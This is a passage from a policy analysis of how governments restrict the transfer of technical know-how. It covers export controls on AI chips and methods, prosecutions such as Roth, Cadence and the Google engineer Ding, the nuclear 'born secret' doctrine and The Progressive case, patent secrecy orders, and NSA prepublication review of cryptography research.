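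If the Commerce Department is in charge, the company looks up the code on the Commerce Control List and checks whether that entry requires a licence for the engineer's country. It must also consider who will use the code and for what. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the company must apply for one and keep the code from the engineer until officials decide. Officials can refuse, or approve access with conditions. A licence for access in the United States would not let the engineer email the code to a colleague abroad, because that would be a separate export.

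The export control procedure depends on the company recognising that its code is controlled and telling the government. If a manager gives an engineer a password to that code, officials have no shipment to stop.

### Other countries' rules

The European Union controls the electronic transmission of listed technology to recipients outside its territory. It has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so a Dutch engineer can usually explain controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Rotterdam without a licence. Technical assistance can still need authorisation if it would contribute to certain weapons. EU law exempts public information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

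Britain has similar rules. It also restricts transfers within the country when the person passing on the technology knows that someone abroad will use it for weapons of mass destruction. Separately, it vets many foreign students before they can take courses in sensitive subjects.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data as well as goods, and applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export China forbids or restricts, including some AI methods.

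### What the rules cover in AI

American controls cover AI chips in far more detail than AI methods. They also cover the technology for designing and making those chips. But when the Commerce Department expanded the chip rules in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States, from the new licence requirements. This made it easier for American companies to keep foreign engineers working on the chips.

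The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the first broad American attempt to control AI models. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It did not restrict published weights or the algorithms and training recipes behind a model. Like any fixed compute limit, the threshold would also have become less effective as algorithms improved.

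The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. On the same day, Commerce warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew their chips would help train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. In January 2026 another rule changed how Commerce reviews sales of some advanced chips to China, but it did not cover methods.

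China has gone further in restricting AI methods. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology and some speech and language technology to its list of technologies that companies need a government licence to export. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok that included its recommendation algorithm.

China also appears to restrict the people who hold AI know-how. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with China's export and technology transfer rules. Manus is an AI company with Chinese founders, and it had moved to Singapore. Such measures address know-how that no control list describes, because experts who stay in China can't explain it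 in person to a foreign employer.

Control lists also change slowly. According to GAO, most items on the Commerce list come from four international arrangements that update their lists once a year. Enforcement officials complained that technology develops faster than regulators can list it. An AI method could spread well before the next update. *TinyZero*, for example, imitated DeepSeek's training method within days of DeepSeek publishing it.

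### Fourteen cases from universities and laboratories

The catalogue by Scott and colleagues, published by King's College London, describes 14 cases involving universities and research institutes, half concerning institutions and half individual researchers. The table separates know-how from goods and shows how each case came to light.

| Case | What was at issue | How it came to light | Result |
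|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College and Birmingham, with a Chinese aerospace group | Research ties | Newspaper report | No violation shown |
| Space training centre in India | Teaching North Koreans | United Nations investigators | Centre said it had barred North Koreans from relevant courses |
| Universities in Italy and Romania | Teaching North Koreans | United Nations investigators | Students changed subject |
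| University of Massachusetts Lowell | Goods sent to Pakistan | Not explained | Suspended penalty of $100,000 |
| Georgia Tech | Course slides posted online | Instructor noticed | State Department found serious violations |
| British nuclear research with India | Joint research | Officials reviewed it in advance | No licence needed |
| Norway's Institute for Energy Technology | Test data for Brazil's submarine programme | Newspaper report | Police investigation |
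| John Reece Roth | Drone research data | Customs and FBI searches | Four-year sentence |
| Ron Fouchier | Virus research paper | Submission to a journal | Licence granted |
| Hu Xiaoxiang and Hamid Reza Karimi, Norway | Research on hypersonic vehicles | Published papers | Expulsions, which both contested in court |
| Jalal Rohollahnejad | Microwave and anti-drone equipment for Iran | Not explained | Prisoner swap before any trial |
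| Yi-Chi Shih and others | Mainly chips sent to China | Not explained | Convictions |
| Bo Cai and Wentong Cai | Military sensor | Undercover investigation | Sentences of 24 and 18 months |
| Yu Long | Files on jet engine materials | Baggage searches | Two and a half years in prison |

Ten of the 14 cases mainly concern know-how or research ties, but only two of those ten, Roth and Long, ended in a conviction. Several others involved no proven violation. The catalogue was meant to illustrate risks, so its proportions don't show how common each kind of transfer is.

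Roth was an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. In 2005 the US Air Force awarded a contract worth about $750,000 to a company that Roth partly owned, for research on using electrically charged gas to steer drones, and the company paid Roth to do some of the work. Under the contract, export controls applied, but Roth insisted on including Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student. At first the company tried to give Xin only the basic research and an American student the sensitive part, but the two students soon began sharing results.

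University officials repeatedly warned Roth not to take project data to China. When Roth returned from lecturing there in 2006, customs agents at Detroit airport copied documents in Roth's luggage. The documents included one of Xin's reports and an agenda showing that Roth had lectured about the project. The FBI then seized a computer and a memory stick from Roth's home. It also found that Xin had emailed Roth a draft paper through a professor in China. The company's co-founder, a former student of Roth's, pleaded guilty and gave prosecutors emails and journal entries. Roth received a four-year sentence in 2009 and began serving it in 2012, after an unsuccessful appeal.

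Roth's case involved only know-how. It covered a deemed export on campus, a lecture, emails and the files he carried, but investigators had plenty of written evidence.

Yu Long worked for an American defence contractor and was applying for jobs at Chinese state institutes. Long had signed agreements not to share controlled information and completed the required training, but kept a company hard drive after leaving and took it to China in 2014. Customs officers searched Long's bags in New York that August and found undeclared cash and a job application to a Chinese aerospace centre. Three months later, a search at Newark airport found files with equations and test results for a titanium used in military aircraft. Long was a lawful permanent resident, so by GAO's definition the employer needed no deemed export licence to show Long the files, and the offence was taking them abroad.

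The Georgia Tech case began with a mistake and involved no attempt to deceive anyone. In November 2009, media staff put the slides for a restricted course on infrared weapon sights on a public server. The instructor noticed fifteen days later. By then, visitors had viewed the slides 660 times, including from China, Pakistan and Iran. The university could count the visits because its server recorded them, but it could not retrieve the copies. The university took six months to tell the State Department.

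Norway's security police became suspicious of Hu and Karimi partly because of papers the two had published openly. Much of the evidence against them was secret. A court overturned both expulsions, but the government won its appeal in Karimi's case. Hu's lawyer said the work was basic research of a kind done in many countries. Hu later lectured at a Chinese military missile research centre, which supports the police's concern but does not prove that Hu passed on controlled knowledge from Norway.

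A United Nations panel of investigators could act on the North Korean cases because Security Council resolutions banned teaching North Koreans subjects such as advanced physics and computer simulation. These cases are the closest precedent in the catalogue for international oversight of knowledge. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024.

### What auditors found at American universities

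GAO visited nine American universities for *Export Controls* (2020), which gives more direct evidence than prosecutions do of how carefully researchers follow the rules. Seven had compliance policies broadly in line with government guidelines, but auditors found gaps at some of the nine in risk assessment, staff training, internal audits and compliance manuals. Universities complained that Defense Department officials misunderstood the term "fundamental research", and the department accepted that some officials had applied it inconsistently.

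GAO assessed the universities' procedures but did not test whether foreign researchers had seen controlled technology without a licence, so a university could do well in the review and still have undetected transfers. Nine universities are also too few to represent all those in the country.

According to the 2022 report, 95 universities sent the Commerce Department 464 licence applications between fiscal years 2016 and 2020. Of these, 76 were for deemed exports, or about 15 a year across all American universities, which had more than 2 million foreign students and scholars in 2019. Licensing officials therefore review little of the knowledge that universities share with these students and scholars. The low number is not evidence of widespread cheating, because most university research is fundamental and needs no licence.

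Enforcement agencies did little to identify where the risks were greatest. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities using a single risk factor. The FBI also relied on one factor to guide its field offices, and Commerce had done no risk analysis. Officials told GAO that foreign adversaries mainly target research that isn't controlled, and that export law gives agents no power to restrict it.

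### Software for listed buyers

Some enforcement depends more on who receives a technology than on what it is. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security risk, and exporters may need a licence to send them even ordinary software.

Jonathan Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit that licensed aviation software developed by the US Army. Soong used an intermediary to hide sales of the software to Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the Entity List. The case came to light after NASA asked the association about its software licensing in China. Soong first lied to the association's investigators and invented evidence of having checked the buyers, but later confessed. The association reported the violations within days of the confession. Soong received a 20-month prison sentence in 2023.

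In April 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute the association, according to Mondaq. The department cited the early report, the association's cooperation and the small scale of the offence, which involved only four unlicensed exports of software in the lowest category of control. Although no physical goods were involved, the association sold finished software rather than unwritten know-how, and the sales left records.

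The 2025 settlement with Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, was much larger. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had put on the Entity List because of its military supercomputers. By 2020, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had made at least 59 illegal exports, including both goods and intangible technology. Employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software and chip designs from Cadence's website.

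Cadence's export control officer told staff about the university's listing on the day it took effect. Some employees in China continued the sales, using an alias for the university. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". The Justice Department does not explain how investigators learned of the sales, but Cadence did not disclose them voluntarily.

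DLA Piper (2025) reports that the exports took place on 56 occasions and were worth more than $45 million. After each agency credited payments made to the other, Cadence's combined penalties were about three times that amount. A penalty that size could make other companies check their customers more carefully, but it would have less effect on an individual researcher who passes on a method without a contract or an invoice.

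### Trade secrets and the Google case

Even when know-how is not on any control list, American prosecutors can charge someone with stealing it if it is a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because its owner keeps it confidential. The information need not have a military use. A more serious offence, economic espionage, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

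Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, faced both charges. According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential text into a notes application in 2022, saving it as new documents and uploading them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them for training. The case concerned know-how about computing infrastructure and involved no transfer of hardware. Google noticed further uploads in December 2023 and soon after learned that Ding had presented a Chinese AI start-up to investors in Beijing.

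Prosecutors said the start-up planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform. Ding had also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's espionage convictions. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

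Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can isolate a company from American business but can't remove know-how it has already acquired.

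AI companies also use trade secret law against one another. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI later sued OpenAI too. In February 2026 a judge dismissed its first complaint against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. A company can often document that a departing employee copied files, but it is much harder to show that a competitor used the information, and harder still if the employee carried it only in memory.

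Trade secret law helps most when the owner wants to stop a transfer. Google looked for suspicious uploads because it had a commercial interest in its secrets. An owner who shares a method with a foreign partner, or publishes it, commits no theft. A research ban would have to cover those transfers and also work that a company never shared.

### What the record shows about deterrence

These cases show that governments can punish transfers of pure know-how, and that some people break the rules despite knowing them well. Roth had been warned repeatedly, Long had signed the company's forms, and Cadence's staff had received an explicit email. The researchers and companies that obeyed similar warnings do not appear in court records, so the cases can't show how many transfers the law prevented.

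They can't show how many it missed either. The number of convictions depends on the number of violations and on the chance that each leads to a conviction:

convictions = violations × chance of conviction

Two convictions could result from four violations with a 50% chance of conviction, or from 200 with a 1% chance. Nobody knows how many violations involve intangible transfers or how likely they are to end in conviction. A rise in prosecutions could mean that more people are breaking the law or that investigators have become better at catching them.

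A penalty also deters less when conviction is less likely. If someone in Ding's position had a 10% chance of being convicted (an invented figure), the expected punishment would be about 36 days in prison. A prospective founder might accept that risk for a start-up that could be worth millions. Others would be deterred by much less, since even an investigation can end a career and a foreign researcher may also face expulsion.

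In all the convictions described here, investigators had files, emails, sales records or goods, and no case rested only on one person explaining a method to another from memory. Airport searches helped catch Roth and Long because both carried documents. Someone who remembers the few lines of mathematics behind GRPO, DeepSeek's training algorithm, would carry nothing for customs officers to find. Tacit knowledge gives some protection, because a recipient may need continuing help and each contact is another chance of detection.

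More aggressive enforcement can harm innocent researchers. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which focused on trade secret theft and economic espionage. University researchers complained that it overstated the threat, because most of the academics charged were accused of making false statements or hiding Chinese ties, not of theft or espionage. Members of Congress and Asian-American organisations raised concerns about ethnic profiling. GAO notes that American science depends heavily on foreign students and that officials consider only a small percentage of them a threat.

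Export controls also have a different purpose from a research ban. They keep knowledge inside a country and leave researchers there free to use it. An American company that never shared its training methods with foreigners would comply even if it improved them as fast as it could. An agreement could adapt the licensing system so that researchers needed permission for certain work regardless of their nationality, but each government would still have to enforce that requirement against its own companies.

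That would be hardest where a government wanted the research to continue. Even with the copied files and evidence from an 11-day trial, American prosecutors could not prove that Ding intended to help the Chinese state. Inspectors who found a forbidden method in a private laboratory would face a similar problem if they had to show that its government was behind the work.

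## Nuclear secrets and patent secrecy orders

Export controls leave researchers free to develop a method and use it in their own country. Two American laws, one covering nuclear knowledge and the other patent applications, can stop people from sharing their own ideas with anyone, even if they never worked for the government, took its money or saw its files.

### Secret from the moment of creation

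Most American secrets become secret when an official decides to classify a document. The presidential order in force in 1980 generally barred officials from classifying private research unless the government acquired an interest in it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, however, created a category called Restricted Data that requires no decision by an official. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information on the listed subjects belongs to this category as soon as someone produces it, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified".

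The 1954 version of the Act defines Restricted Data as data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so a physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would have created Restricted Data. Under the penalties in force in 1980, sharing such data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country carried up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person intended that result. The government could also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

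Congress first considered a narrower law. Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information, but legislators could not find a workable way to separate the two. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control, and the final Act covered almost everything. According to Quist, the doctrine assumes that a new discovery could be so important that the government needs to control it before anyone has assessed it.

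Information is Restricted Data if it fits the definition, so officials decide only what to release. The 1954 Act requires them to identify and declassify data that they can publish without undue risk. They can also move information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons into a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Until officials release Restricted Data, people need a security clearance to see it.

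### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The main court test of the doctrine began with a magazine article. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate nuclear secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few science courses at university, spent six months reading widely, visiting weapons factories and museums, searching the records of Congress and interviewing officials. He then wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government never argued that he had seen or stolen classified material.

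*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how the article reached the authorities. The editors had sent drafts to outside reviewers. A graduate student among them gave a copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine not to print it and then sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors later submitted the final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained secrets. On 8 March 1979 the government asked a federal court in Milwaukee to block publication, and the court issued a temporary order the next day.

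The magazine argued that the information was already public. It also said that the Act punished people who "communicate" Restricted Data but did not mention publishing, and that citizens had no fair way to know what was still secret. Government lawyers accepted that some of the facts were public, but argued that no public source described the American design correctly and that even Morland's original ideas were secret as soon as he had them.

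Judge Robert Warren agreed with the government that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He added that Morland had needed skill to recognise and combine the relevant public facts. Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He considered a mistake that contributed to nuclear war worse than one that restricted the press, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

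DeVolpi and colleagues, four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, thought the danger was small. They had reviewed a draft and found that it contained serious technical errors and gave none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes needed for a working weapon. A country using the article would still have needed a development programme costing billions of dollars. The four helped the defence, so they were not neutral. One of them, George Stanford, nevertheless worried that the article would remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt someone to start a weapons programme.

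The injunction could not stop others from reaching similar conclusions. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, put much of the same information in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin daily, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, no American court had ever blocked a publication for so long.

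Because the government withdrew, the appeals court never ruled on the doctrine. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), noted that Warren had not expressly addressed it either, though he had arguably accepted it by finding the Act neither vague nor too broad. The committee reported that neither side had found clear evidence in the Act's history of whether Congress meant to cover publishing. It also pointed out that information that is born secret never goes through an orderly classification process that a judge could review. The judge can only ask whether the subject matter fits the definition.

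The government had less trouble with Silex Systems, an Australian company that developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers tuned to one form of the element. Governments feared that others could use the process to make bomb material. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of it as Restricted Data, apparently the only publicly known case in which privately developed information has been classified this way. Unlike Morland and Hansen, who wanted to publish, Silex had little reason to resist. It wanted to protect a commercial secret, it had an American partner, and the American and Australian governments had already signed an agreement on the technology.

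### How a patent application becomes secret

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In return, the inventor must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled reader to make the invention. The House committee illustrated the military risk of publishing with a paint that let American warships stay at sea for 18 months during the Second World War without losing much speed. A Navy lawyer said he could give a rival a barrel of the paint and the rival could not copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application would be "a book which tells the complete story". Similarly, an AI model's published weights reveal much less than its training recipe.

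The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold that description. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first screen each application for subjects on a list from the defence agencies. According to a union court filing reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The current list is secret, so inventors can't check it before they apply. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that a declassified list from 1971 included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons.

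If a private inventor's application raises concern, the USPTO shows it to the defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the USPTO must issue a secrecy order. If the government already has a property interest in the invention, the agency holding that interest can request an order on the weaker ground that disclosure might be harmful.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The first mainly prevents illegal exports and allows other uses. The second applies the normal rules for classified information to an application that contains it. The third is a general order for everything else. Each lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

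While an order is in force, the USPTO can't grant the patent, and the inventor can't discuss the invention without permission. A deliberate breach can bring two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent. The House committee found that, under USPTO rules, an order still covered the invention even after the inventor had abandoned the application.

An inventor can ask the USPTO to cancel or change the order, or to permit disclosure to particular people. The USPTO forwards the request to the defence agency, which decides. If the request fails, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing why the agency wanted secrecy. The USPTO expects only about five requests a year to cancel an order, and about 20 to change one or permit disclosure.

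Inventors can also claim compensation, but the order makes their losses hard to prove. In 2007 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanović applied to patent a fluid spray that would protect aircraft by blinding heat-seeking missiles. Breaking Silence Press' *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026) reports that they received a secrecy order in January 2009 and that the Air Force later rejected their claim. Their lawyer said that inventors normally prove a loss by showing that buyers were interested, but a secrecy order forbids them to approach buyers. The couple sued in 2014 and received their patent in January 2015. Court papers listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* show that they settled for $63,000 that December.

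### How many orders there are

Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order. The table gives the number of orders in each American fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. The figures up to 2024 are official and come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from Breaking Silence Press, which credits the Federation.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | New John Doe orders |
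|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

Over these six years, 94 of the 776 new orders, or 12%, went to private inventors. The share varies widely. In 2018 it was about half (43 of 85), according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the orders in force cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so the state is usually restricting its own staff and contractors. The jump in 2024 fits this pattern, since the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of that year's new orders and none of the year's orders went to a private inventor.

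The USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, according to its director, Squires (2026). That is roughly one John Doe order for every 26,000 applications. The public figures don't show whether the rate is low because few private inventions are dangerous or because a two-minute check misses many that are.

### What the House committee found in 1980

The House committee found that the patent secrecy system operated with almost no outside control. The USPTO could do little more than tell an agency that an invention was already public. Defence departments had delegated the decisions to much lower-ranking officials. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

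Secrecy orders had also barely been subject to annual review, because orders issued during a national emergency lasted until six months after it ended. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept such orders in force until March 1979. An order could also remain in force after the invention was declassified. In 1970 the Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

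The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, Congress had passed a special bill for one, and ten were still open. Two of the largest settlements went to International Telephone and Telegraph and General Electric, which could afford to pursue their claims for years.

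This gave private inventors a reason to avoid the patent system. The committee said inventors had to choose between publishing without protection and applying for a patent at the risk of government confiscation. The report is old, and agencies must now renew each order every year, but defence agencies still decide on requests to lift their own orders.

### Why nuclear secrecy partly worked

Nuclear secrets were useful only to someone with the right materials. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, specialised factories and a lot of money. Using an AI method requires chips, but ordinary businesses own millions of them, and the first public imitation of DeepSeek's R1 method cost under $30. Matching R1 itself cost far more, so the scarcity of chips still gives some protection.

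The small number of nuclear experts also helped. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. This first attempt failed, mainly because of communication problems with a leading French team. By June 1940, American scientists had set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. Authors who agreed to delay publication could keep their original submission dates, which preserved their claim to have been first.

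One of the papers they held back reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had also measured graphite but got the wrong answer, so they turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Nobody can know that, but the case shows how much a single paper could matter when only a few laboratories could use it. AI has far more researchers, and another group may soon think of a method that one group withholds, as Hansen's letter showed even for the hydrogen bomb.

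Government money gave officials a third advantage. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. Quist suggests that the many academics who took part then found secrecy easier to accept in peacetime. Private companies do most of the leading AI research, and their staff have never worked under such rules. Companies do guard valuable methods, as Silex did, but only while secrecy suits them, and they can publish when that brings them users or recruits.

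According to Quist, secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project in at least one instance because scientists in one part of it could not learn what others knew. A similar rule in AI would slow honest researchers who need to compare results. Parties to an agreement to halt progress might welcome that delay, but a government competing with a rival would not.

### Methods that never reach the Patent Office

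The patent office can review an invention for secrecy only if someone applies for a patent on it. AI developers often publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, or keep them as trade secrets, as OpenAI did with o1. American courts also refuse patents on abstract mathematical ideas, which makes some algorithms hard to protect. A researcher who feared a secrecy order could avoid one by not applying.

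Screening can come too late even when a developer applies for a patent. Google filed its first patent application on the Transformer in May 2017, and its researchers posted their paper online less than three weeks later. In January 1980 the House committee found a backlog of 64 working days for security screening. With a delay that long, examiners would have screened Google's application after the method was available to every rival. American law also lets inventors file up to a year after publishing. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013, which widened the exceptions for early disclosure, made secrecy orders less effective.

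A born-secret law for AI would close this gap, because it would apply whether or not anyone sought a patent. If Congress made all data on methods that greatly reduce training compute secret, researchers would have to recognise such a method as soon as they thought of it, often before anyone had tested it in a large model. Congress failed to separate basic from applied nuclear science in 1946, and the line is even less clear in AI, where one page of mathematics can be both a scientific result and a working tool. Warren's reasoning would make secret methods even harder to recognise, because a new combination of published techniques could also be secret.

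### Secret restraint and secret progress

Both laws restrict who may learn something but don't prevent the government from using it. During the Second World War, the American military used a General Electric radar invention while a secrecy order covered the patent application. A state that made its best AI methods secret could likewise keep developing them, and a rival would have less evidence of what it was doing.

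Secrecy can also conceal restraint. In October 1949, scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Some of them hoped that an American refusal would set an example and help to limit war. The debate was secret, and the government did not declassify the scientists' report until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that an open debate might have delayed the bomb and that secrecy removed a chance of an international ban. The Soviet Union might have developed the bomb even if it had known about the recommendation, but secrecy gave it little chance to respond.

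Governments cooperate on keeping inventions secret. The Federation of American Scientists lists bilateral agreements on defence patents and secrecy between the United States and 15 other countries, including Britain, Japan and Sweden but not Russia or China. These agreements let friendly states share secrets they all want to protect. An agreement to limit AI research would require rivals to show each other enough of their work to prove that they had stopped. Under a law modelled on Restricted Data, an engineer who showed the code to a foreign inspector could go to prison unless the government had authorised it.

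## Prepublication review from cryptography to AI research

Governments can also ask researchers to submit their work for prepublication review, which lets an authority object or suggest changes before the work is published. American officials set up a voluntary version for academic cryptographers in 1981, after warnings and a secrecy order caused an outcry. In late 2026, the US government approached the leading AI companies about cryptography and reportedly asked them to stop some of the research altogether.

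### The NSA and the professors

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. Until the mid-1970s it had almost no academic competition. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented RSA, a cipher that came to protect much of the internet. *Scientific American* told its readers how to get the paper by post.

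In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its conferences and journals might be breaking arms export rules, which at the time covered cryptography. Meyer wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later accepted that the NSA had not ordered the letter. Researchers still took the warning seriously. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented two students' papers because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor could better withstand prosecution.

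In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had developed with a student. The university's chancellor protested publicly, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed the order on a bureaucratic mistake.

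Research grants caused another dispute. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for part of a project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected, fearing that NSA funding would give the agency control over publication.

### How voluntary review worked

Inman had suggested that the NSA needed powers over cryptography like those the government had over nuclear research. Congress did not grant them, so the agency negotiated. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a study group from the main professional societies in mathematics, computing and engineering, along with the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review.

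The NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it. Authors working on those subjects would send their manuscripts to the agency before publishing. The agency would reply promptly, and if it wanted changes it would explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author would remain free to publish the paper unchanged.

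Davida, the study group's only dissenting member, argued that even voluntary restraint would damage research that businesses and private citizens needed. Many American academics submitted papers for review, though some sent them to colleagues at the same time. The agency asked for changes to only a few papers, so taking part was little burden for most authors.

Prepublication review faded as cryptography grew. By the late 1980s cryptographers had regular conferences in America and Europe, and banks and software companies wanted their own ciphers. A leak in 1989 showed that the NSA could by then do little by objecting to a paper. Ralph Merkle of Xerox had written one on fast ciphers for ordinary computers. The agency advised against publishing it and Xerox complied, but copies had already gone to outside readers. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained one and posted it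 online.

### What officials may classify

The NSA had to use patent law against Davida because it could not classify the work directly. President Carter's 1978 order on classification, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes, exempted private research unless the government acquired an interest in it or the researchers had used classified information that officials had given them. The order expressly did not affect patent secrecy.

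President Obama's 2009 order has much the same effect because its definition of classifiable information covers only what the government owns, controls or produces, or what others produce for it. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

An AI company that develops a training method with its own staff, money and chips would normally fall outside these rules. They could apply if the company did the research under a government contract or in a joint project. A company that accepts help from an intelligence agency may therefore give the agency a legal claim to keep the results secret.

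### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the argument moved to the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption system called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it and the source code. The State Department told him to get an export licence first. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rule violated the First Amendment to the American constitution, which protects free speech.

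A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The judge also ruled that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, objecting that officials had no firm deadline for deciding on applications and that a refused applicant could not get a prompt hearing in court. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, and the court never issued a new decision.

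Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over posting encryption programs on a course website. Officials had told him that he needed no licence for a printed book chapter containing the code, but did need one for the same code in electronic form. The trial judge found that source code was mainly a tool and ruled for the government. In April 2000 a different appeal court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. Because code also makes a computer do something, the court said, judges must weigh that protection against national security. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, the appeal ruling still stands, but it binds federal courts in only four states.

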